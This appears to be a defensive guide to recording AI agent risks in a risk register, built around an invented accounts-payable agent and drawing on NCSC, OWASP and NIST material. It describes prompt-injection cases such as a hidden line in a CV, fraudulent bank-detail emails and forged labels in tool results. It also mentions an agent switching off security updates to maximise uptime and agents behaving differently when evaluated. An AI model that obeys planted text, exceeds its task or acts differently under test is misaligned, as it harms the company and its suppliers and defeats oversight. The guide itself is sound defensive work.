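# Managing the risks of AI agents: prompt injection, tool misuse, retrieval poisoning and unbounded resource use

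## How an AI agent works and what a risk register records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, carrying them out through software tools and reading the results. Organisations use agents to write code, search the web, edit files and answer correspondence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, reports that agents are increasingly used in critical infrastructure and defence. Agents share many risks with other software and add some of their own. They can obey instructions planted in what they read, use their tools harmfully, rely on corrupted documents or memory, and consume resources without limit.

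Organisations commonly track their risks in a risk register, a maintained list that gives each risk's cause, consequence, estimate, owner, treatment and review date. Adding an agent to the register requires some knowledge of how agents work and what the columns mean.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It works in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and adds them one at a time to what stands before. On its own it cannot open a mailbox or move money. A program around the model supplies that ability by running the same few steps over and over:

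1. The program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, memory and the results of earlier steps.
2. The model produces output. This is either an answer in prose or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as "send email" with an address, a subject and a body.
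3. The program checks that the tool call is well formed, applies any permission rules the developer wrote, and executes it.
4. The program adds the result to the context and returns to the first step. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, or when the program reaches a limit that somebody set.

The model keeps nothing from one step to the next, so the context must contain all the information it uses. Its tool call is only text until the program executes it. The program holds the credentials, such as a bank password, and has whatever permissions the deployer (the organisation using the agent) has granted. Ordinary code can therefore block a tool call before it is executed.

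The Australian guidance lists an agent's parts as the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a governance framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, lists four: model, tools, instructions and memory, which includes the knowledge base. For managing risk, it seems better to treat the knowledge base and memory separately, because different people write to them.

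A company's documents rarely fit into one context, so an agent has to search for the few passages it needs, usually by similarity search. Software first cuts the documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector: a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. At search time the software turns the query *q* into a vector in the same way and scores each passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between the two:

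similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

If each text were represented by two numbers instead of hundreds, a query at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 against a passage at (0.6, 0.8) and 0 against a passage at (−0.6, 0.8). The program then adds the few highest-scoring passages to the context. Practitioners call this method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The score measures only how close two texts are in subject. Unless the developer filters separately for date and origin, a contract that expired in 2021 can rank as high as its replacement, and a false passage can rank as high as a true one.

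Memory that lasts between sessions is also stored outside the model. The program saves notes, which the model often writes through a tool call, and loads the relevant ones into a later context. These notes change the model's input but leave its trained parameters unchanged. A wrong note can therefore keep affecting outputs as long as it remains stored.

Some agents also create sub-agents for particular tasks, using an ordinary tool call. The main agent outputs an assignment, the program starts a second loop with its own context and tools, and that loop's final answer comes back as a tool result. If the sub-agent reads a ninety-page contract and returns three sentences, the main agent receives only those three sentences.

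### An accounts-payable agent

An invented company, for example, uses an agent in its accounts-payable office, which checks and pays suppliers' invoices. The agent reads 400 supplier emails a day and searches an index of 50,000 contracts and policies. It sends email, and it schedules payments of up to $10,000 without approval; a person must approve anything larger. It also keeps notes on suppliers from one session to the next.

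One invoice might pass through the loop like this.

| Step | What happens | Outside text that enters | Action that leaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The program loads the instructions, saved notes on a packaging supplier, and the supplier's new email with an invoice for 280 pallets at $29, total $8,120 | The email and invoice; also the notes, which rest on earlier emails | None |
| 2 | The model outputs a search for the agreed pallet price; the program returns five passages, one of which sets it at $28 | Contract text, some of it drafted by the supplier | None: the search stays inside the company |
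| 3 | The model outputs an email that queries the $280 difference; the program sends it | None | An email in the company's name |
| 4 | The supplier replies with a corrected invoice for $7,840; the program adds it to the context | The reply and the new invoice | None |
| 5 | The model outputs a payment request for $7,840, with the account number from the corrected invoice; the program checks the amount against the limit and schedules the payment | None | $7,840 to a bank account |
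| 6 | The model outputs a note that this supplier first billed at the wrong price; the program saves it | None | None, but the note will enter later contexts |

Everything went well here and the company saved $280, but the $10,000 limit was the only part of the process that ordinary code enforced. Choosing the right contract clause, comparing prices and accepting the reply as genuine all depended on the model's output. The limit also applies to each payment separately, so if each of the day's 400 emails led to one $10,000 payment, $4 million would go out without anyone's approval.

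Khoo and colleagues sort agents by capability, meaning what an agent can do on its own. The agent in the example has two capabilities that reach outside the company: transacting business and writing officially on its employer's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of their scenarios involves a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The company in the example might reply that a $10,000 ceiling makes its task low-risk, but it would need to support that claim with an estimate of the risk, recorded in a risk register.

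### The vocabulary of risk

The most widely applicable definitions come from *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization's guideline for organisations of any kind, usually cited as ISO 31000. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, though most registers concentrate on bad effects.

ISO then divides a risk into a source, an event and a consequence. A risk source, or cause in everyday language, is something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances". A consequence is an outcome of the event that affects objectives. Suppose a thief gets into a supplier's mailbox and sends a company's accounts-payable desk an invoice with a new account number. The thief's access is the cause, the payment to the wrong account is the event, and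 the consequence is that the company loses the money and still owes the supplier.

ISO defines likelihood as the chance of something happening, whether measured or judged. It defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the effect people assume. ISO plans to replace the 2018 text of *Risk management* with a third edition, and closed comments on the committee draft on 1 March 2026.

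The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts this vocabulary into practice in its IR 8286 series on cybersecurity risk. The lead report, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), covers the register. Companion reports cover estimating risks, ranking them and choosing responses, combining registers across an organisation, and analysing business impact.

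Quinn and colleagues want a risk description to set out a whole scenario, such as a hurricane causing a storm surge that floods a data centre, damages file servers and reduces revenue. An analyst can't estimate anything from "I'm worried about floods" or "the AI might go wrong".

### An ordinary entry

The sample register in the same NIST report contains an entry for a lost portable computer. Its fields are these.

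| Field | What it records | The sample entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | A reference number | 5 |
| Priority | Rank within the register | 2 |
| Risk description | The scenario | A portable workstation containing digital designs is lost, for example in a taxi |
| Category | A heading for grouping risks | System and communications protection |
| Likelihood | Estimated chance of the scenario | 0.8 |
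| Impact | Estimated size of the consequence | 0.7 |
| Exposure | Likelihood combined with impact | 56% (moderate) |
| Response type | The treatment | Mitigate |
| Response cost | Estimated cost of the treatment | $275,000 |
| Response description | What people will do | Encrypt disks, track devices remotely, back up the designs |
| Owner | Who is accountable | A named person |
| Status | Current condition | Updated |

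The exposure is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. This score ranks the entry against others scored in the same way. Because impact is rated on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is neither the chance of losing the computer nor a sum of money. To estimate the loss in money, the company must put a dollar value on the designs. If they were worth $500,000 (an invented figure) and 0.8 was the chance of losing them in one year, the expected loss would be $400,000 a year, which the company could compare with the $275,000 cost of the response. Quinn and colleagues prefer such numerical methods where the data allow them, and ask for a consistent time frame across the register, but the sample entry gives no period for its 0.8.

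Inherent risk is the risk before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after. Encryption prevents someone who finds a computer in a taxi from opening the designs on it, but the computer is just as likely to be left there, so the likelihood stays at 0.8. If encryption cut the impact to 0.1, the residual exposure would be 0.08. Quinn and colleagues also distinguish the residual risk an organisation aims for from the residual risk it ends up with, which should be no higher than the target. Few organisations start with no controls, so the report mostly uses the term "current" risk.

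The template has room for only one assessment, so an organisation that wants to show how much it expects its controls to reduce risk must add a second. The extra column seems worthwhile for an agent because its controls vary a good deal in reliability.

### Deciding what to do about a risk

Whether 0.08 or $400,000 is acceptable depends on risk appetite, the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to take to meet its objectives. Senior leaders set it in broad terms, and managers turn it into narrower statements of risk tolerance. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes a retailer whose leaders want minimal disruption to customer websites. Under the matching risk tolerance, regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for at most 5% of customers.

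The accounts-payable company might declare a low appetite for the risk of paying the wrong party and tolerate at most $20,000 of misdirected payments a year, a total that two such payments at the approval limit would reach.

An organisation can treat a risk in four ways, and NIST describes roughly the order in which to consider them. If the exposure is within tolerance, the organisation can accept the risk and keep monitoring it. If not, it can make the event less likely or less damaging, which NIST calls mitigation. The company could lower the approval limit, or have a clerk telephone the supplier whenever an account number changes. It could also transfer part of the risk, typically through insurance, although it would still bear any loss of a supplier's trust. If no combination of these brings the exposure within tolerance at a sensible cost, managers either revisit the tolerance with their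 superiors or avoid the risk, here by removing the agent's payment tool.

Treatments can bring risks of their own. Telephone checks delay payments, and late payment may breach a contract.

Each entry also needs an owner, the person accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements. Somebody else may do the daily work. For example, a finance systems manager might run the agent while the chief financial officer is accountable for its payments. To keep the register short, Quinn and colleagues put the date of the next assessment and the assumptions behind the estimate in a separate risk detail record. They suggest reviewing entries at least annually for risks that no longer apply, and checking the archive for old ones that have come back. Between reviews, indicators can give earlier warning. For the accounts-payable desk, a rise in emails asking to change account numbers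 would be a sensible indicator.

A risk register works well for a lost computer. The company can count how many machines went missing last year, and a finder can't read an encrypted disk without the key. But in the accounts-payable agent, the same model compares prices and reads the thief's email, and what it does with the next invoice depends on the text that arrives with it. The register has to change when the component at risk is a model that acts.

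## Model, agent and application failures: where the difference lies

Many agent failures are ordinary software defects, which engineers already know how to find and repair. Others come from the way the model turns text into output, and changing the surrounding code does not remove their cause. An organisation should identify which kind of failure it has before estimating the risk, because a repairable defect needs a deadline in the risk register, while a lasting weakness needs limits on the damage it can do.

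### A test for locating a failure

A failure can be classified by the change that would remove its cause. If correcting a particular piece of code or configuration would remove it, the failure belongs to the application layer. If developers would have to change how they connected the model to its tools, permissions, memory, retrieval or loop, it belongs to the agent layer. If the cause lies in how the model turns its context into output, so that no fix to the surrounding code removes it, the failure belongs to the model layer.

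The accounts-payable company might meet any of these five failures.

| Failure | Change that would remove the cause | Layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A visitor types database commands into the search box on the company's website, and the database runs them (SQL injection) | Send the visitor's text to the database separately from the command | Application |
| A developer leaves the access key for the payment service in public code | Cancel the key and store its replacement somewhere private | Application |
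| The agent's email tool can write to every mailbox in the company | Restrict the tool to one mailbox | Agent |
| The agent obeys a sentence in an email that tells it to pay a different bank account | None known | Model |
| The agent repeats the same search all night and runs up a $9,000 bill | Stop the loop after a fixed number of steps | Agent |

SQL is the language in which most programs query databases. A careless program builds its command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a supplier's name followed by a further piece of SQL, the database receives a single string and executes all of it, which might mean handing over a table of passwords. The standard repair is the parameterised query. The program first sends a command with an empty slot in it, and the database works out the command's structure. The program then sends the visitor's text to fill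 the slot. By that time the structure is fixed, so the database can only treat the text as a name to look up, however the visitor words it. (A slot can hold a value but usually not the name of a column to sort by, so programmers check column names against a fixed list.)

The leaked key would still be an application failure if the developer had written it into the agent's instructions and the agent had repeated it to a supplier. Taking the key out of the instructions would remove the cause. SC Media reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover an agent's hidden instructions and to keep credentials out of them.

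The email case is harder. The company could make a loss less likely by filtering suspicious messages, taking away the payment tool or phoning the supplier, but the model would still tend to follow instructions it finds in emails.

For the runaway loop, the answer depends on how the register describes the event. If the event is a $9,000 bill, a step limit removes the cause. If it is the agent's failure to recognise that its search is finished, a step limit only cuts the failure short, and the cause is probably in the model. An ordinary bug can also start a loop. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents makes them replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks, until the tool calls and messages strain the system.

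### The NCSC's argument

The best-known case for a separate model layer comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote it for security professionals because he had noticed that many of them assumed the two attacks were alike.

In one example, a developer instructs a model to score CVs for a recruitment system, and a candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This looks much like SQL injection, because text supplied as data ends up working as a command, but there is an argument that the two are different.

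1. A database engine treats commands and data differently. Commands are things the engine does, and data is what it stores or uses in a query.
2. Programmers can therefore enforce the separation, and a parameterised query enforces it whatever the input. Hardware can do something similar: some ARM processors tag memory according to its purpose and enforce the tags.
3. A language model makes no such distinction internally. It receives a run of tokens and predicts the next one.
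4. No equivalent of the parameterised query therefore exists for language models. Developers can try to detect attacks, train models to give priority to instructions over data, or mark which text is data, but all of these lay the distinction over a technology that lacks it.
5. The risk therefore persists, and organisations should reduce its likelihood and impact instead of waiting for a fix.

David C concludes that if a system's remaining risk is unacceptable, it may not be a good use of a language model. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which has been around for nearly 30 years and peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. It took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Organisations are now building language models into most kinds of application, and if the NCSC's argument is right, prompt injection has no equally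 complete fix.

### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead of as code injection. In a confused deputy problem, a person manipulates a program that serves them, and has more authority than they do, into using that authority on their behalf.

A textbook example is a compiler, a program that translates source code and writes the result to a file. Suppose the compiler also has permission to write to the computer centre's billing records. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites the records. Programmers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's own permissions for any file the user names.

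The repair works because the compiler receives the file name as a separate item from a known person. But when an agent's context contains the developer's instructions, a contract and a thief's email, all three can influence the same tool call, and the call contains no record of which text produced it. The program therefore can't apply the thief's permissions to the part of the request that came from the thief. This is roughly why David C calls language models "inherently confusable", although he doesn't explain the mechanism in these terms.

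Some agents are confused deputies of an older kind that can be fixed. The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs software patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Ordinary code could check who is asking and refuse the deletion. That check would not stop a thief who emails instructions to the accounts-payable agent, because the thief never logs in and the company itself has asked the agent to process the email.

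### From "no separation today" to "never"

David C usually qualifies his claim, writing that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. At one point, though, he says without qualification that the risk can't be mitigated, which is a stronger claim than his premises support.

A model that works by predicting tokens can still learn to distinguish instructions from data. If developers train it on many examples of ignoring instructions in documents, it will tend to predict text that ignores them. But training can't guarantee that the model will always observe the distinction. A database fixes the structure of a parameterised query before it sees the visitor's text, so no wording can change that structure. A model has only learned a tendency from examples, and an attacker can search for wording unlike any of them. Token prediction therefore seems a much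 stronger argument against a guarantee than against any ability to make the distinction.

Future models might also have some separation built in. For example, each token could carry a label for its origin that no text could forge. David C's claim is only about "current" models, so it doesn't rule this out. But a model would still have to learn to respect the labels, and it would again be hard to guarantee that it always did.

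A second difficulty is that labels, even if they worked perfectly, could stop attacks that look like commands but not false statements. The value in a parameterised query only fills a slot, whereas a supplier's email is supposed to change what the agent does, for example by correcting an invoice so that the agent pays less. If a thief writes that the supplier has changed banks, the email contains a false statement of a kind that is often true, but no instruction for the model to ignore.

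Developers can get closer to a guarantee by keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses tool calls. Such designs restrict what the agent can do, but they don't make the model any harder to fool.

The claim that the risk can never be fixed is therefore unproven, but there is good support for the claim that no single repair exists now. It makes sense for a register to treat the risk as permanent and to list the lack of guaranteed separation among the assumptions to check at each review. A company that wrongly assumes the risk is permanent will keep some approval limits it no longer needs, whereas wrongly assuming it has been fixed may lead the company to pay a thief before it discovers the mistake.

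### The case for treating it as ordinary cyber security

Many security professionals think the model gets too much attention. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems are IT systems that run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems, so established practices such as access management, monitoring and incident response apply to them. An agent's autonomy can amplify conventional risks, which the agencies think makes these practices more important.

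Steve Wilson, who co-led OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, argues that the hardest problems are now outside the model. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his view that the danger lies in the tools, credentials and scopes that an organisation gives an agent. Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check between the model and everything downstream, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is an executive at the security company Exabeam, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

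An agent can act only through ordinary software, where code can block an action such as a payment. Companies have long faced a similar problem with employees who believe fraudulent emails. They have never had a patch for that, so they rely on spending limits and second signatures. A separate AI risk team might spend its year studying attack texts while the agent keeps write access to every mailbox.

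OWASP's incident data appear to support this view. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project leads gave practitioners' votes three quarters of the weight in the 2026 ranking and incidents the rest. The incidents came from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) reports that the project gathered 7,714 of them and used the 6,639 with enough detail. Prompt injection topped the list again, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone.

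OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. That is possible, but the record would look the same if victims failed to notice attacks, companies kept quiet about them, or attackers had easier ways in. A count of public incidents is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the model layer is safe.

The two camps agree on most of what to do. The UK's NCSC is one of the agencies behind the Australian guidance. David C wants safeguards that constrain the system's actions without depending on a language model. OWASP's leads tell developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the list, says in a statement published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that the work is to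 limit, before a fooled agent acts, what it can reach.

The main disagreement is about the risk that remains once the permissions are right. The accounts-payable agent has to be able to pay invoices, and it uses the same permission to send $7,840 to a thief's account as to the supplier's. Adjusting permissions therefore cannot block one payment without blocking the other. Telephone checks or a lower limit would help, but they would slow payments down. The ordinary view is right about where most of the controls go, but less convincing in its claim that the risk itself is ordinary.

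### What is different in practice

A tester who finds an SQL injection flaw can usually reproduce it at will, and can confirm after the repair that it has gone. A model typically chooses each token with some randomness, so the same email may fool it on Tuesday and not on Wednesday. If a planted instruction works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

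1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. The true figure could well be higher, because a determined attacker learns from failed attempts. Test results for a model are therefore rates, and a single run without a failure is very weak evidence that the model resists attack.

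Prompt injection also has no patch in the usual sense. A provider can retrain a model to resist a known attack, which lowers the attack's success rate but does not show that the weakness is gone. Blocking known phrases is less effective, and David C warns against relying on it because there are endless ways to reword an attack. A team can close the risk register entry for a database flaw after repairing it, but the entry for an agent that reads outside email stays open as long as the agent is in use.

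Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses. A defect in one company's invoice program affects only those who run that program. But if a model tends to follow a certain style of planted instruction, agents built on it for bookkeeping, recruitment and customer service may all do the same, though their developers share no code. Shared software libraries spread defects in much the same way, but installing a corrected version of a library removes the defect. An attack may even work against another provider's model, since providers train on similar text.

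Finally, an agent's behaviour can change even when nobody at the company has changed anything. Providers update the models they host, and an update that improves price comparison might also make the agent more or less likely to follow instructions in an invoice. A test result applies only to the model version tested. It may not even describe how that version behaves in use, because agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian guidance warns. The company should therefore test the agent again and review the estimate after a model update, without waiting for the annual review.

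### How far the four failures belong to the model

The layer test shows that prompt injection, tool misuse, retrieval poisoning and unbounded resource use are not all peculiar to language models, although people often describe them that way.

| Failure | Cause in the model | Cause in the agent's design | Ordinary defect that can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | The model follows instructions in untrusted text | The same agent reads outside text and holds powerful tools | A bug loads outside text into the developer's instructions |
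| Tool misuse | The model misreads a request or takes a harmful shortcut | The agent has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | A tool fails to check who is asking |
| Retrieval poisoning | The model relies on a false passage | Too many people can write to the store, or the search ignores origin and date | A bug lets an outsider edit the store |
| Unbounded resource use | The model repeats steps or writes far more than necessary | Nobody set a limit on steps, time or spending | A program retries a failed request forever |

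Only prompt injection is fully a model-layer failure. It could not occur without the model's tendency to follow planted text, although the agent's design determines how much harm results.

TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists three causes of tool misuse: ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Developers and deployers can remove excessive privileges, but they have less control over how the model interprets an ambiguous goal. The Australian guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. No attacker is involved, and the agent may well need access to those settings for other work.

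Retrieval poisoning is perhaps the failure most evenly spread across model, agent and application. Access controls on the store are ordinary security, and filtering by origin and date is part of the agent's design. But once a convincing false contract is in the store, the model has little to check it against. A human clerk might be fooled by the same contract, so even the model's share of this failure is not always unique to models.

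Of the four risks, unbounded resource use is the closest to an ordinary application failure. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP traces it to a lack of adequate controls over consumption. A spending cap is ordinary code and works regardless of what the model outputs. The model does contribute, because some inputs can make it generate far more text than a task needs. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) treats such threats as an emerging area of research. With a cap in place, the worst result is unfinished work and a bill of known size. This can still cause harm if suppliers go unpaid, but the company can estimate that harm much as it would for any other outage.

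### OWASP's two lists

Security teams often label register entries with OWASP's categories. OWASP publishes one list for applications that use language models, last revised in August 2026, and another for agents, first released in December 2025. According to its leads, the language-model list covers models as components inside an application, but when the model becomes an actor, with tools and lasting memory, "the risk moves to the OWASP Agentic Top 10".

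*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces the agentic list and illustrates six of its ten entries, each with a public incident. The two lists classify the four failures as follows:

| Failure | Language-model list, 2026 | Place in 2025 | Agentic list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1. Prompt injection | 1 | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| Tool misuse | 3. Excessive agency | 6 | ASI02, tool misuse; ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |
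| Retrieval poisoning | 5. Data and model poisoning; 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 4; 8 | ASI06, memory and context poisoning |
| Unbounded resource use | 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | No entry of its own |

Prompt injection and goal hijack are closely related, but prompt injection describes how the attacker gets in, while goal hijack describes what happens to the agent's objective. The agentic list groups poisoning risks more neatly than the language-model list. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI06 as covering document stores, memory and context together. The language-model list separates corrupted data from weaknesses in the search itself.

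The last row is a problem for a company that follows the leads' advice and uses only the agentic list. That list has no heading for a runaway bill, even though an agent's loop makes one more likely. The nearest entry is probably ASI08, cascading failures, which is about false signals spreading through automated pipelines. It seems better to use both lists.

Unbounded consumption rose four places in the 2026 language-model list, the largest climb of any entry. Help Net Security reports that practitioners now give more weight to exhausted resources and costs. One reason may be what OWASP calls cost asymmetry, where an attacker spends very little to trigger very expensive computation. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese developer site's walk-through of the official document, adds that connected tools can turn one request into a chain of operations. OWASP therefore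 considers the traditional limit on the number of requests insufficient.

A diagram in the 2026 edition sorts the entries by their role in an attack, which suits a risk register better than the ranking does. DCOD and Eric describe it as three rings. Prompt injection and poisoning are in the outer ring, as ways in. Excessive agency and vector weaknesses are in the middle, where they amplify an attack, and resource consumption is at the centre with the impacts. The rings roughly match the division of a risk into cause, event and consequence. An entry for the accounts-payable agent might therefore combine three of OWASP's headings in one scenario, where a planted instruction reaches an agent with too many tools and the agent runs up a large bill. The diagram fits accidents less well, because an agent can get stuck in a loop without any attacker.

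The ranking is three quarters opinion, and a company can't use third place to work out how likely it is to be affected. Secondary accounts of the ranking also conflict. The security vendor Invicti calls excessive agency the biggest climb, although it rose only three places. Invicti also says sensitive information disclosure is the only entry where votes and incidents fully agree, while Bargury says the agreement is clearest for excessive agency.

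Some of the confusion may come from OWASP's website. Eric found that its main page still presented the 2025 list as the latest on 12 August. The numbers also changed between editions, so "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026. A register entry that cites an OWASP number should therefore give the year.

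## Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its developer or user. The source can be the person talking to the agent or an outsider with no access to the agent.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the agent's user writes the planted text. If the accounts-payable company let suppliers chat with its agent about unpaid invoices, a supplier could obtain a rival's prices by typing a message that imitates a notice from the developer. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page, a shared file or a tool result. The attacker needs no account with the company, and the company's staff may never see the text.

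Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules, for example to explain how to make a weapon. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intentions the attack defeats. A jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer and usually produces content harmful to the public, while a prompt injection defeats the user's intentions and usually causes a particular victim to lose data, files or money. Direct injection fits neither description neatly, because the user is attacking the company that built the agent.

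A model can resist direct prompt injection much better than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect rate is the relevant one for an agent that reads 400 outside emails a day.

Some instructions in documents are legitimate. In one task in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the amount and the account from the file, so an agent that ignored all directions in documents would fail. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful instructions from third parties.

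### The new bank details

Suppose a supplier's email says "please use our new bank details" and gives an account number. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have got into the supplier's mailbox and copied an earlier, honest notice, changing only the number.

A rule based only on the text must treat these two emails alike, because nothing in the wording or the digits shows who owns the account. Complying with both means paying the thief, while refusing both leaves an honest supplier unpaid. A better model doesn't help, because the email doesn't contain the information needed to decide. An urgent, misspelt message does deserve more suspicion than a routine one, but a careful thief can avoid those signs.

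Whether an agent should act on an email asking it to change a supplier's account depends on who sent the email, whether that person is allowed to change the account, and whether the company has given the agent the job of updating accounts. Statements in the email can't prove any of these, and the sender's address proves little if a thief controls the mailbox. A clerk who phones the supplier to check should use a number from the company's own records.

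The company's instructions determine whether this is prompt injection. If they tell the agent to update accounts from suppliers' emails, the agent has followed a bad procedure. If they require a phone check and the email causes the agent to skip it, that is prompt injection. The company loses the same money either way, so its risk register should describe the event as a payment to the wrong account and list both causes.

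### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from some sources over others. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) likens earlier models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposes that a model defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. Typically, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, which rank above anything in a tool result.

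Developers teach a model this ranking by generating conversations in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, and rewarding the model for following the higher-ranked text. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the 2024 version as having three levels and using an older model, GPT-3.5. It also reports that no published method had used more than three or four levels, or made the training penalty depend on how serious a violation was. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data also reinforces the ranking, because the model obeys the developer's instructions in most recorded conversations.

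The model learns the rank of each text from labels that the surrounding program adds to the context. A wrong label therefore gives an attacker's text more influence, especially when the training has worked well. *When Context Gets Root* cites an attack that forges such labels inside tool results. A program can strip exact copies of its labels from incoming email, but the model may also respond to a loose imitation.

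Ranking instructions also helps only when two of them conflict. The email about new bank details conflicts with nothing unless the company has written a rule about account changes. If the company adds a rule such as "never change an account number because of an email", the email will conflict with it, and the model has been trained to handle such conflicts. The model will then probably refuse more often, though this is not guaranteed.

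### Marking untrusted text

Microsoft's *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposes changing the appearance of untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. The program can do this in one of three ways:

- Delimiting puts a special marker before and after the text.
- Marking repeats a special character throughout the text, for instance between words.
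- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code that the model can read.

The developer then tells the model to treat anything in this form as material to work on, not as instructions. Microsoft found that spotlighting significantly reduced the success of attacks. Each method has a drawback, though. An attacker who guesses the delimiter can write a false ending and add text after it. Encoding prevents this because the program encodes the attacker's text along with the rest, but a weaker model may misread the encoded text.

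Google tested a version on its Gemini models, inserting a marker at every eighth character of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's explanation, because it suggests the model had trouble reading the attack and had not learned where the text came from. Google expected the method to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

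### Detectors

A detector is a separate, usually small model that scores each piece of text before the agent reads it. Its developers train it on examples of harmless text and known attacks. If the score passes a threshold, the program discards the text or stops the agent. Companies like detectors because they can add one without changing the agent's model.

False alarms are a serious problem for an agent that reads a lot of legitimate email. At 400 emails a day, the accounts-payable agent reads about 100,000 in a working year. Suppose 20 of them are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of legitimate emails. Staff would have to check about 1,018 alarms to find 18 attacks, and the detector would miss the other two.

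Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user. Some looked like routine office procedures, so a detector that blocked them would also block real ones.

Providers often combine these defences. Microsoft uses carefully worded developer instructions, spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

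### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in four simulated settings: an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs every ordinary task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The bank, for example, has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs. The four settings together have 97 tasks and 629 pairs. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see whether the attacker succeeded. The researchers avoided using a model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

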